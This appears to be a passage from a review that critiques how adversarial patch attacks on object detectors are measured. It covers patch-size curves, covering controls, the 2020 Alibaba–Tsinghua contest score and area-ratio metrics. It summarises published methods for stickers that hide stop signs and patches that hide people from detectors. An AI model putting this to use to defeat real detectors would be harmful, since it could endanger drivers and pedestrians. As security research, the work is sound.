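With a peak opacity of 0.4, the first three ovals lower stop-sign AP by 1.3 points each. The next four lower it by 6.5 points each, and the last five, from ten to fifteen, by 1.0 point each. The curve is therefore S-shaped. The attack does little below a threshold number of ovals, and adding more barely helps once the curve reaches a plateau. Zolfi and colleagues attribute the plateau to ovals covering one another.

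AP does not fall in proportion to patch size, so any ranking by a single number, such as effect divided by size, depends on the size tested. The AP drop per oval is 1.3 points with three ovals, 5.3 with eight and 3.2 with fifteen. By this measure, the same method would look about four times as efficient with eight ovals as with three.

The main result, from a sticker with eight ovals, also lies off the curve. Judging by the results for seven and ten ovals, this sticker should leave an AP of about 61, but it leaves 52.7, slightly less than the sticker with ten. Extra tuning or chance in the optimisation could explain the difference. Training several stickers of each size from different random starts would show how much of it is due to chance.

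In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues tested a simpler lens sticker, a single coloured strip that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. They attacked a YOLOv5 trained on Chinese traffic signs and counted an attack as successful if the sign's label no longer appeared in the output. The table gives some of their success rates.

| Opacity | Strip 10% of image width | 50% | 90% |
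|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| 0.3 | 93.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |

Here, opacity affects the success rate more than width does. Doubling the opacity of the faintest, narrowest strip adds 35 percentage points, while making it nine times as wide adds only 16. Above an opacity of about 0.4, the success rate is almost at its maximum, so two attacks compared in that range would probably score about the same even if one was far better at lower opacities.

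The point of saturation depends on the detector and its task as well as the attack. Tiliwalidi and colleagues tested strips with an opacity of 0.5 against detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday objects. Between the narrowest and widest strips, the attack's success rate rose only from 33.6% to 50.8% on Faster R-CNN and from 44.4% to 55.9% on RetinaNet. The gap between the two detectors shrank from 10.8 to 5.1 percentage points.

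The AP curves for two attacks can also cross. Suppose one attack lowers AP by 20 points when its patch covers 5% of the bounding box and by 35 points when it covers 20%. Another lowers AP by 5 and 60 points at the same sizes. Which attack a paper recommends would then depend on whether it tests small or large patches.

Comparing single results from different papers is riskier still. Tiliwalidi and colleagues list 42.47% as the digital success rate of Zolfi and colleagues' older sticker, next to 93.75% for their own attack, but the 42.47 is a drop in AP, in points, rather than a share of missed signs. The newer method also searches for a new strip for each digital image, whereas Zolfi and colleagues made one sticker for all images. The 51-point gap therefore does not measure how much stronger the newer attack is.

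### Patch size on a person

Studies of person detectors usually vary the size of a patch on the body, but their size labels are easy to misread. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* trains patches against detectors already hardened against earlier patches. It uses patch sizes of 25%, 50% and 75%, measured relative to the shorter side of the person's box, not its area.

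| Label | Share of a square box | Share of a box 2.5 times as tall as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 75% | 56.25% | 22.5% |

Tripling a patch's scale label multiplies the patch's area by nine. On a graph with the label on the horizontal axis, an effect proportional to area would curve upwards, and a reader could mistake the curve for a threshold. The same label can also mean different sizes in different papers. *DAP* (2023), which tests patches at scales from 0.3 to 0.6 of the person's box, notes that its 0.5 corresponds to 0.2 in an earlier paper.

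Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the patch size tested. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* examined Feature Norm Clipping, which caps unusually strong signals inside the detector. With a patch covering 10% of a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.3, while the defended one stayed above 53 against every patch tested. The researchers then enlarged the patch in steps to 1.5 times its original width, or 22.5% of the same box. At the largest size, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one against patches designed with the defence in mind.

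The defended detector's AP stayed above 60 as patches designed without knowledge of the defence grew larger, so size alone did not defeat the defence. The number of pixels the attacker could optimise did not explain the result either, because every patch was 300 by 300 pixels before scaling.

A fair curve also requires patches of every size to be equally well trained. *DPatch* (2018), whose standard patch measured 20 by 20 pixels, compared three sizes and trained each patch for 200,000 steps so that all three came close to full strength. With less training, the results could have reflected differences in training speed as well as size.

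*Area is all you need* (2023) tested whether optimising a patch for small sizes can make up for its smaller area. The specialised patch did worse than a standard one at every size, and the paper concludes that total area is the larger factor in a patch's effectiveness. The result supports this only in part, because the difference between patches of the same size shows that design also matters.

### Covering or pattern?

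A larger patch also covers more of the object, and *DAP* gives this as the reason its larger patches work better. To find out how much the pattern contributes, researchers need a control like the noise squares of Thys and colleagues. Such a control is a plain or random patch with the same size, position and random changes as the trained one.

Zolfi and colleagues compared their sticker with three controls in a physical test. They placed each one on a camera lens and filmed driving videos playing on a screen. One control had the same number of ovals as their sticker, but with random positions, colours and slants. The other two were fully coloured sheets, one red and one cyan. The table gives the share of objects that the detector found without a sticker but missed with one.

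| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Red sheet | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Cyan sheet | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals account for almost half of the missed stop signs and for most of the harm to detection of other objects. Optimising the ovals raises the miss rate by 21.7 percentage points for stop signs but only 2.3 for other objects. Optimisation affected the other classes more in the digital test, where it lowered their AP by about 10 points compared with random ovals.

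The coloured sheets hide far more stop signs than the optimised sticker, but they also hide nearly everything else from the detector. Because they cover the whole view, they serve as a check on selectivity but not as a control of equal size. If Zolfi and colleagues had reported only missed stop signs, a sheet of cyan film would have seemed the best attack.

In Tiliwalidi and colleagues' tests, the attacker needed an average of only 1.23 attempts per success with the widest and most opaque strip, so at least three-quarters of the successes must have come on the first attempt, before any optimisation. A random strip of that size would probably have done almost as well.

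*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* uses plain grey squares in 11 shades as its control. At the 50% size, these squares lowered an ordinary YOLOv10's AP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) from 59 to 52. In the simplest experiment, adversarial patches lowered AP by another 10 points on average and 16 at most. Both effects would be larger if everyone wore a patch, because about half of the people in the test had none.

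A grey square lacks the contrast and fine detail of an adversarial patch, so testing one cannot rule out that any busy texture would work. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* therefore tested a flipped copy of the adversarial patch, which has the same area, colours and level of detail. The flipped copy performed poorly, which suggests that the detector responds to the specific pattern. In the same study, the detector FCOS was the most vulnerable to an adversarial poster, but plain covering did not work against it.

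Researchers can account for the control in different ways. Suppose a detector finds 100 people without patches. A grey square hides 40 of them, and an adversarial patch hides the same 40 and another 30. The plain success rate is 70%, which includes the effect of covering. Subtracting the control's 40% leaves 30%. Researchers can also count only the 60 people the detector still finds with the grey square. The adversarial pattern hides 30 of those, a rate of 50%.

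Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, adopt this last calculation and call it the conditional attack success rate (cASR):

cASR = people found behind the grey square but not behind the adversarial patch / people found behind the grey square

Subtraction can understate the pattern's effect when covering people causes most of the missed detections. If the grey square had hidden 80 of 100 people and the adversarial patch had hidden all 100, subtraction would give 20% and cASR would give 100%. But cASR would then be based on only 20 people, probably the easiest to detect.

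The correction also affects comparisons between detectors. Liang and colleagues explain that covering the middle of a person most harms models that draw tight boxes, because their boxes then overlap less with the true one. A plain success rate would therefore make these models look the most vulnerable to the pattern. The researchers tested six object detectors and five models that locate objects from a written prompt, using patches half as wide as the shorter side of the box. The cASR ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the prompted models.

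Covering people with a patch does not always reduce detection. On street scenes, InternVL3-2B, one of the prompted models, correctly located about 276 of 999 people (27.6%) without a patch and 305 with the grey square.

A whole curve needs controls at more than one patch size. A larger plain patch also hides more people, and once a patch covers someone completely, its pattern can add nothing. The pattern's contribution should therefore rise at first and later shrink, even while the total AP drop continues to grow.

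The same limit applies to defences that find a patch and black it out, because the blacked-out area still covers part of the person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that defences locate larger patches more accurately but leave the detector with a lower AP. The loss of the covered area could explain at least part of the lower AP, since even a defence that blacked out exactly the patch's pixels would produce an image like the control.

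## A 2020 competition that rewarded removing boxes with few pixels

A graph of AP against patch size does not show which attack is best overall. A competition needs a single ranking, so its organisers must decide beforehand how much to reward a smaller patch. Tsinghua University and the technology company Alibaba did this for their 2020 Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, which drew 1,701 teams. *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (Dimitrov and Zhu, 2021) lists it as one of two contests for that year's CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

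### The task and its limits

Each team received about 1,000 photographs from COCO, resized to 500 by 500 pixels, and altered them to stop detectors from finding any objects. According to the organisers' description, reproduced with one team's code in *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the competition involved 20 classes of object and four detectors. The teams had access to two detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The organisers kept the other two secret, so success on them depended on whether an attack carried over to unfamiliar detectors.

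Teams could change at most 2% of an image's pixels, or 5,000 of 250,000, and the changed pixels could form at most ten patches, according to *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020), which describes the winning entry. These limits excluded any attack that changes the whole image, however faintly. *Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2020), which describes the 17th-place entry, adds that pixels belonged to the same patch if they touched along a side or at a corner, and that a changed pixel could take any value.

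### The score

For an image x, its altered version x* and a detector, Liu and colleagues give the score as:

S = (2 − R / 5000) × (1 − min(F(x), F(x*)) / F(x))

- R is the number of changed pixels in all patches together.
- F(x) and F(x*) are the numbers of boxes that the detector outputs on the original and the altered image.

The first factor is an area bonus, and the second is the share of boxes removed. The final score is the sum over all images and all four detectors.

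*Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) and *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao) give the same formula in different notation. All three papers divide by the number of boxes on the original image, so each image carries the same weight however many objects the detector finds. Suppose one image has a single box and another has 19, and an attack removes only the single box. The average share removed is 50%, although 19 of the 20 boxes remain. The minimum in the formula keeps the score from going below zero if an attack adds boxes.

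RPAttack, a 2021 attack that gradually drops the least important pixels from its patches, uses a version of this score for images of any size. Its three scores are an area bonus, a score for the boxes removed, and the product of the two. The area bonus is 2 − (altered fraction of the image / 0.02) up to 2%, the same as in the contest, and zero above that.

| Altered fraction of the image | Pixels in a contest image | Area bonus | Boxes to remove for a score of 1 |
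|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 | 1.95 | 51% |
| 0.32% | 800 | 1.84 | 54% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2.01% | 5,025 | 0 | impossible |

Hiding 54% of the boxes by altering 0.32% of the pixels therefore earns the same score as hiding all of them by altering 2%. On VOC photographs, RPAttack altered 0.32% of the pixels and made both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN miss every object, which corresponds to a score of 1.84.

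Within the limit, the bonus stays between 1 and 2, so a small area can at most double a score. An attack that hides less than half as many boxes as a rival therefore always scores lower, however few pixels it changes. Dividing the effect by the area would favour small patches far more. An attack that hides 20% of the boxes with 0.32% of the pixels would then score 62.5 percentage points per percent of the image, while one that hides all the boxes with 2% of the pixels would score 50. Under the competition's rule, the first attack scores 0.37 and the second 1.00.

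### The jump at 2%

An image scores 1 if the attack hides every box with 5,000 pixels, but 0 if it uses one more. This hard limit holds all teams to the same maximum and stops them from painting over large objects, but the ranking can depend on where the organisers set it. Suppose attack P hides 60% of the boxes with 0.5% of the pixels, and attack Q hides all of them with 1.5%. The table shows how they would score under other limits, with the bonus scaled to match.

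| Limit | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 4% | 1.13 | 1.63 |

The competition score also doesn't reflect progress made above the limit. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, restrict existing attacks to the pixels on which a detection depends. For one attack, this cut the average share of altered values from 98.7% to 7.2%, at a similar success rate. An image with either share would score zero in the competition.

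Because the limit is a share of the image, its strictness also depends on how many objects the image contains and how large they are. In a photograph with 20 objects, a team has 250 pixels per object. If the only object measures 50 by 100 pixels, the team can paint over all of it and still score 1. Some later attacks set the limit as a share of the object instead.

### Boxes instead of average precision

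The second factor counts the boxes above a confidence threshold, which was 0.5 for YOLOv4 and 0.3 for Faster R-CNN. The count ignores whether the boxes are correct, so it can give a completely different result from AP. The next table treats the invented test set of four people as a single image with a threshold of 0.5. Before any attack, the detector outputs four boxes above that threshold, and AP over the full list of boxes is 90.

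| Attack | AP after the attack | Boxes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves all confidences | 90 | 100% |
| Hides one person and adds a false box | 55 | 0% |
| Removes only the false box C | 100 | 25% |

The second attack lowers AP by 35 points but scores zero, while the third improves the detector's accuracy and still gets a positive score. An attack that gave every object the wrong label would also score zero. The score therefore suits only vanishing attacks, which were the aim of the contest.

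Teams designed their attacks for this count. The loss function that Liu and colleagues used for YOLOv4 gives a box with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5 a thousand times the weight of a box at 0.2 or less. Pushing a box's confidence far below the threshold would have used more pixels without adding to the score.

Results from a real detector show a similar gap between AP and the number of objects found. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, tested RPAttack on aerial photographs.

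| Detector | mAP, clean → attacked | Relative drop | Recall, clean → attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 → 53.2 | 40% | 90.3 → 69.7 | 23% |
| YOLOv4 | 89.5 → 50.4 | 44% | 90.0 → 29.6 | 67% |

The two detectors lose about the same amount of mAP, but YOLOv4 loses nearly three times as much recall as the other. Its mAP after the attack is higher than its recall, which is normally impossible for the same list of boxes, so Sun and colleagues probably measured recall at a higher confidence threshold than mAP. If so, many of YOLOv4's correct boxes survived with low confidence and would be counted as removed under a high threshold.

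### Totals and averages

Teams' published scores are hard to compare because some cover four detectors and others only two. The score for each image can reach almost 2 points per detector, so the total for 1,000 images can reach almost 2,000 per detector, or almost 8,000 for all four.

| Team | Place | Published score | Detectors | Average per image and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 3,761 | all four | 0.94 |
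| Bao | 4 | 3,140 | all four | 0.78 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 | 3,071 | two known | 1.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | 2,415 | all four | 0.60 |

RPAttack's 1.84 is also an average for the two known detectors, though on different photographs. Over 1,000 images it would total 3,680. This is not directly comparable with the slightly better winning total of 3,761, which includes two detectors that the team could not examine.

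Hidden detectors made a large difference. Bao earned 1,610 points on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 on the two hidden detectors combined. Zhao and colleagues scored 3,071 points on the known detectors, against Bao's 2,784, but finished three places lower. If both papers describe the final entries, Zhao and colleagues gained at most 69 points on the hidden detectors.

The winning team's attack also worked to some extent on detectors it wasn't designed for. When Liu and colleagues designed it for YOLOv4 alone, it scored over 2,500. YOLOv4 could account for at most 2,000 of those points, so the other three detectors contributed at least 500. Designing the attack for both known detectors raised the total to about 3,560. Adjusting the number of pixels to each image's difficulty added the remaining 200 points.

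A total score gives only a range for the share of boxes removed. Since the area bonus lies between 1 and 2, the average share removed lies between half the average score and the full average score. On the hidden detectors, Bao's average of 0.18 means the attack removed between 9% and 18% of the boxes. Across all four detectors, the winners removed between 47% and 94%. Publishing the two factors separately, as RPAttack does, avoids this uncertainty.

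### From squares to grids and lines

Zhao and colleagues first placed solid square patches where several detectors were most sensitive, and scored 1,507 on the known detectors. Replacing the squares with grids, which leave some pixels inside the patch unchanged, raised the score to 2,400. Finally, they used grids of three sizes, up to 70 pixels wide, and reached 3,071. They describe the idea as covering a larger region while changing a moderate number of pixels.

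Part of this gain may not come from stronger attacks. If a solid patch uses the full 2% and a grid changes only half of the patch's pixels, the area bonus rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so the score rises by half even if the grid hides no additional objects. Zhao and colleagues also combined the results of several grid densities and sizes, apparently keeping the version that scored best for each image, so the later scores also benefit from more attempts.

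Other teams arrived at similarly thin shapes:

- DPAttack, which finished second, used grids and star-like shapes that spread out from a centre.
- Bao placed a thin cross on the centre of each object and argued that squares and circles waste pixels.
- Liu and colleagues picked the 10 to 35 most influential pixels at a time and joined them with lines.

Zhang and colleagues had taken the opposite approach, keeping a pixel only if at least half of its neighbours were also selected, which produces compact blobs. After reviewing the leading entries, they concluded that lines have more effect than blocks and need fewer pixels. They suspect, but did not test, that this is because detectors process an image by moving small windows across it, and a line crosses more of these windows than a block of the same area.

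In their trial on 100 images, changing more pixels improved the attack's score against Faster R-CNN but not against YOLOv4, where it stayed at about 53 out of a possible 200. They attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's lower confidence threshold, which means the attack has to reduce each box's confidence further before the box is no longer counted. The number of pixels worth changing therefore depends partly on a detector setting. For the contest, they tried several pixel limits and kept the best result.

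### Why the cap on patches did not keep them compact

The cap of ten patches prevents a team from scattering its 5,000 pixels evenly over the whole image, because each isolated pixel counts as a patch. Without the cap, a team could change one pixel in 50, or about every seventh pixel in each direction, and produce sparse noise instead of patches.

But a connected patch can still be very spread out. The next table compares shapes that each count as one patch.

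| Shape | Changed pixels | Altered fraction | Area bonus | Region it spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square, 50 by 50 | 2,500 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 1% of the image |
| Grid, 100 by 100, ten thin lines each way | 1,900 | 0.76% | 1.62 | 4% of the image |
| Grid, 500 by 500, five thin lines each way | 4,975 | 1.99% | 1.01 | nearly the whole image |

The smaller grid spans four times the area of the solid square but earns a higher bonus. A solid square as wide as that grid would change 10,000 pixels, twice the limit.

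In a photograph with more than ten separate objects, a team that wanted to alter every object had to connect some of them. A one-pixel-wide line across a gap of 100 pixels lowered the bonus by only 0.02. Pixels that touched at a corner counted as connected, so a diagonal line needed no extra pixels to fill in its steps. Liu and colleagues used such lines to stay within the cap. For the easiest images, they left two points unconnected only if the line between them would need more than 100 pixels.

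The organisers state that fewer patches lead to a higher score, but the formula counts only the total number of pixels, so ten small patches score the same as one patch of equal total area. A stricter cap on the number of patches would not have made them compact, since even the grid across the whole image is a single patch. A limit on the area of the smallest rectangle around each patch would have penalised grids and long diagonals, but not horizontal or vertical lines.

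### Few pixels can still be easy to see

The area bonus depends only on L0, not on how strongly each pixel changes. Brightening 800 pixels by 200 levels gives a bonus of 1.84. Brightening 6,000 pixels by a single level would be practically invisible but would exceed the 2% limit.

The contest gave teams no reason to make their changes faint. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their images is obvious because the rules did not limit its strength, and add that stronger noise generally transfers better to other detectors. Since two of the four detectors were hidden, stronger noise could even raise the score.

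Pixel count is a better guide to visibility when the attacks make the same kinds of change. Navaratnarajah and colleagues applied blur, noise, small shifts and brightness changes to the pixels on which YOLO's detections depended. Successful changes outside the object's box altered about 948 pixels on average, compared with 3,001 for those inside it. They also had lower L2 and LPIPS, the learned distance between images. Changes outside the box removed the detection less often, in 3.3% of cases compared with 7.8% for those inside it.

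Sun and colleagues dropped the competition score and reported mAP, recall, L0 and L2 separately. They also limited the change within each patch to 10 levels. On aerial photographs, their attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 47.8, compared with 53.2 for RPAttack, and left recall lower too. It altered 5.9% of the image instead of 11%, with a lower L2. Their attack did better on all four measures, so it ranks first without a composite score. Both attacks would have scored zero in the contest, although RPAttack needed only 0.32% of the pixels on VOC. In the aerial test, RPAttack's patches cover a fixed share of each object, and the limit of 10 levels presumably requires a larger area.

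Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua ran another contest in 2021, this time on programs that assign one label to a whole image, and abandoned the pixel limit. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe an automatic score that multiplies the success rate by two measures of image quality. One compares the altered images as a group with the originals. The other is based on LPIPS:

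LPIPS factor = √(1 − 2 × (LPIPS − 0.2))

The factor is 1 for any LPIPS up to 0.2 and falls continuously to zero at 0.7. It is 0.89 at 0.3 and 0.45 at 0.6. A slightly more visible attack therefore loses part of its score, whereas under the 2020 rule it could lose all of it.

The organisers used this automatic score only to help select finalists, then had people rate the successful images from a new set. Among the eventual top five, the team GoodAdv had the lowest success rate in the second automatic round (76.0%) and the fourth-highest automatic score, but it finished second. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the good visual quality of its images. Advers ranked second by automatic score but finished fourth.

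## Searching for the smallest patch that hides an object

The 2020 contest limited the area an attack could alter and scored how many boxes it removed. Researchers can instead fix the result, such as hiding one particular person, and look for the smallest patch that achieves it. Zhu, Su and colleagues did this in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* to compare published attacks with their own, the Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch (LDAP).

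### Growing each patch until it works

The main test used 1,454 photographs from COCO. In each one, the target was a large, unobstructed person whom all four detectors in the study detected when no patch was present. For each rival attack, Zhu and colleagues started with small patches and enlarged them until the detector missed the person. An attack succeeded only if no box labelled "person" overlapped the person's true box, so a box around only part of the person counted as a failure, as it does under PASR.

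The rival attacks differ mainly in where they put the patches:

- DPatch uses one rectangle in the top left corner of the image.
- AdvPatch, the patch of Thys and colleagues, sits in the centre of the person.
- RP2-Sticker, which other researchers designed for stop signs, uses one rectangle on the upper half of the object and one on the lower half.
- UPC-7P covers seven places: the upper arms, thighs, calves and abdomen. It is a version of an attack by Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, who wanted patterns that could pass for ordinary clothing.

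Zhu and colleagues added two simple layouts of their own, with two rectangles side by side and with four in a grid.

LDAP has no fixed layout. It starts with ten rectangles, and an optimiser adjusts their positions, sizes and patterns to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L(attack) + λ₁ × area + λ₂ × texture

The attack term sums the detector's confidence in "person" over all the candidate boxes on the target. Boxes that fit the person better count for more. The texture term is the L2 norm of the pattern, which keeps the patch close to the original image. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, rise a little at each of 2,000 steps, so the penalty on large or conspicuous patches grows steadily. Some of the ten rectangles shrink to nothing during the search, which takes about six minutes per image.

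### Four measures, one table

The central measure is the Mean Area Ratio (MAR), the patch area divided by the object area, averaged over the N objects that the attack hides:

MAR = (1/N) × Σ (patch area / object area)

Zhu and colleagues define the ratio's denominator only as the "target object region", which could mean the person's outline or the bounding box. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing results within the study than for comparing them with other papers.

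The second measure is the attack success rate (ASR) under an area limit, the share of images in which the attack hides the person with patches whose area is below a set percentage. The third is LPIPS, a learned distance between the altered image and the original. The last is adversarial detection accuracy (ADA), which is how accurately a small neural network separates attacked images from clean ones. Zhu and colleagues train the network, then test it on 500 images of each kind. A lower ADA means a stealthier attack, and an ADA of 50% is no better than guessing.

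The table shows the results on Faster R-CNN.

| Attack | Patches | ASR under a 10% limit | MAR | LPIPS | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 1 | 0% | 96.70% | 0.101 | 97.2% |
| AdvPatch | 1 | 6.2% | 18.57% | 0.026 | 87.5% |
| Two side by side | 2 | 10.7% | 18.41% | 0.033 | 89.7% |
| RP2-Sticker | 2 | 7.4% | 14.72% | 0.026 | 88.6% |
| Four in a grid | 4 | 36.0% | 12.82% | 0.031 | 91.0% |
| UPC-7P | 7 | 47.9% | 10.12% | 0.029 | 89.8% |
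| LDAP | up to 10 | 63.6% | 9.36% | 0.012 | 73.1% |

LDAP ranks first on all four measures, but the order of the other attacks depends on the measure. UPC-7P ranks second by area and by success, but fourth by LPIPS and fifth by ADA.

### Smaller but easier to spot

UPC-7P needs little more than half the area of AdvPatch, yet the program detects it slightly more often (89.8% against 87.5%). With 1,000 test images per attack, chance could explain this gap of 2.3 percentage points. The difference is much clearer on YOLOv3, where UPC-7P needs 5.74% of the object's area and AdvPatch 8.17%, but the program's accuracy is 85.3% for UPC-7P and only 75.0% for AdvPatch. LDAP needs almost the same area as UPC-7P (5.61%), but its ADA is just 62.5%.

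In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the regions that LDAP had chosen on Faster R-CNN and optimised the pattern again without the texture term. The patches still covered 9.36% of the object and hid just as many people, but ADA rose from 73.4% to 85.3%. The change in pattern alone therefore accounts for the rise of about 12 percentage points in ADA.

LPIPS doesn't predict what the program will recognise either. Without the texture term, LDAP has an LPIPS of 0.068, more than twice that of UPC-7P, but the program recognises UPC-7P more often.

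The number of patches may matter too. On the detector SSD, the fixed layouts placed on the person all need 7% to 10% of the object's area, but ADA is 78.4% for the single central patch, about 87% for the two-patch layouts, 93.4% for four patches and 92.0% for seven. This may be because several patches give a program more edges to find and more chances to find a patch, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation. LDAP also uses several patches, and its results show that feathered edges and a matching texture can outweigh the effect of their number.

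UPC-7P's high ADA may not apply to the attack as Huang and colleagues designed it. Their method uses a mathematical projection to keep each pattern close to a natural picture. Zhu and colleagues removed "image projection" from the attacks they reproduced, along with the steps that prepare a patch for printing. If "image projection" refers to Huang's projection, Zhu and colleagues tested UPC-7P without the part that makes it look natural.

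### Why the "small" DPatch came out largest

In 2018, *DPatch* described its patch as small. A 20-by-20-pixel square in the corner of the image, trained to be detected as a television, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to about 1. For patches trained to be detected as a cow, increasing the area 16-fold made hardly any difference. The mAP was 0.38 with a 20-by-20-pixel patch and 0.29 with an 80-by-80-pixel patch.

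A 20 by 20 patch covers 2% of the 100 by 200 box in the earlier examples. A square patch with 96.7% of the box's area, DPatch's average in the later study, would be 139 pixels wide.

The two studies gave the patch different tasks. The original study trained the patch to make the detector treat it as the only object in the image, and measured success by a lower mAP over all 20 classes. Zhu and colleagues required the patch to hide one chosen person completely, from a corner that usually did not contain that person. They explain the result by noting that only a limited region of the image influences each of a detector's predictions. A patch outside the region around the person has no effect, so it has to grow until it reaches that region.

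If this explanation is right, DPatch's area ratio largely measures where people stand in the image. Suppose a person's box measures 100 by 200 pixels and is in the middle of a 640 by 480 image. A square patch in the corner must be 270 pixels wide to touch the box, so its area is 365% of the box's. If the box measures 250 by 400 pixels and is also in the middle, the patch needs to be only 195 pixels wide, and its area is 38% of the box's.

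However, distance from the person cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the original DPatch experiments had not limited the patch's pixel values to the valid image range. When they added this limit and placed the patch at random positions, the patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 55.4 to 39.6. They then trained a patch to raise the detector's error on the real objects, instead of training it to be detected as an object. This patch lowered mAP to 13.8 at random positions, although it covered at most about 8% of the image. Some positions must have overlapped objects, but the same was true for DPatch.

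A patch can therefore suppress objects it does not touch, at least on YOLOv3. In the later study, DPatch's area ratio is also much lower on YOLOv3 (43.9%) than on Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues describe DPatch there as lowering the highest "person" score, which is not the original paper's objective. The 96.7% figure therefore comes from a corner patch with a different objective, and the published DPatch might have needed more or less area.

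### Attacks or layouts?

The other competing attacks also differ from their published versions. AdvPatch, by Thys and colleagues, was a single printed design meant to work on anybody, at various angles and in various light. In the later study, the patch grows separately on each photograph and does not have to work when printed. On three of the four detectors, it also lowers the "person" score instead of the general score for an object being present. So the area ratio of 18.57% does not show how large a printed AdvPatch would have to be.

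The study's strongest comparison is between patch layouts. In another test, Zhu and colleagues kept LDAP's objective but fixed the patch in one position, similar to AdvPatch's. On Faster R-CNN, this version needed 17.70% of the object's area, nearly as much as AdvPatch. Letting the rectangles move reduced the area to 9.36%. The number of rectangles also matters. LDAP needed 15.8% with five rectangles and 9.31% with fifteen, hardly less than with ten.

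Part of the measured area may be due to the search procedure. Zhu and colleagues write that they enlarged the rival patches gradually, but do not give the step size. If each step added 2% of the object's area, the search would overshoot the smallest working size by about 1 percentage point on average, which is more than the 0.76-point difference between UPC-7P and LDAP on Faster R-CNN.

The comparison also doesn't control for the patch simply covering the person. Even a plain grey patch will hide someone if it grows large enough. The success rate in Pavlitskaya and colleagues' *Suppress with a Patch* controls for this. Like Liang and colleagues' cASR, it compares the adversarial patch with a plain one, here white, of the same size and position. A search like Zhu and colleagues' could control for covering by also enlarging a plain patch until it hid the person. AdvPatch's 18.57% of the object's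 area would be impressive if the plain patch needed 60%, but if it needed 25%, most of the effect might come from covering.

A patch that is only just large enough may also be fragile. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch for one fixed position, where its success rate was 95%. After a shift of a single pixel, the rate dropped to about 18%. The smallest patch that works on a stored photograph could be much too small for a moving camera.

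### Averages over successes only

MAR leaves out the images in which an attack fails, so an attack that works only on easy targets could score well. Suppose one attack hides 10 of 20 people with patches covering 5% of each, and fails on the other 10 at any patch size. Another hides all 20 with patches covering 8% of each. The first attack would have the lower MAR even though it hides half as many people.

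Zhu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by calculating MAR only when the success rate is at least 95%. Up to one image in 20 can still be left out of the average, and those images are likely to be the hardest to attack. For example, if an attack hides 19 of 20 people with patches covering 10% of each person, but cannot hide the last even with a patch covering the whole person, its MAR is 10%. Counting the failure as 100% would raise the MAR to 14.5%.

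The success rate under an area limit includes every image, but it depends heavily on the limit. For people in COCO photographs, the limit was 10% for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, 7% for SSD and 6% for YOLOv3. The study also covers shifted boxes and cars in driving videos, making 16 combinations of task and detector. In all 16, the limit equals LDAP's own MAR rounded up to the next whole percent.

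Such a limit favors LDAP, because LDAP succeeds within it on most images and a slightly larger attack does not. On Faster R-CNN, UPC-7P's average of 10.12% is just above the 10% limit, and its success rate is 16 percentage points lower than LDAP's. On YOLOv3, both averages are below the 6% limit, and the success rates are nearly equal, at 63.1% and 63.8%. Under a limit of 50%, nearly all the attacks except DPatch would presumably score close to 100%.

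Limits that vary by detector also hide differences in robustness between detectors. LDAP's success rate is almost the same on Faster R-CNN (63.6%) and YOLOv3 (63.8%), but Faster R-CNN has the looser limit, and the attack needs two-thirds more area there (9.36% against 5.61%). Across all 16 combinations, LDAP's success rate stays between 58.7% and 69.6%, largely because of how the limits were chosen.

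MAR and the success rate can also rank attacks differently. On Faster R-CNN, RP2-Sticker needs less area on average than two patches side by side (14.72% against 18.41%), but it hides fewer people within the 10% limit (7.4% against 10.7%). The side-by-side layout evidently does well on a few easy targets and poorly on the rest. A curve of success against area would show both facts, but *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that papers rarely report one.

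### Who trains the program that looks for patches?

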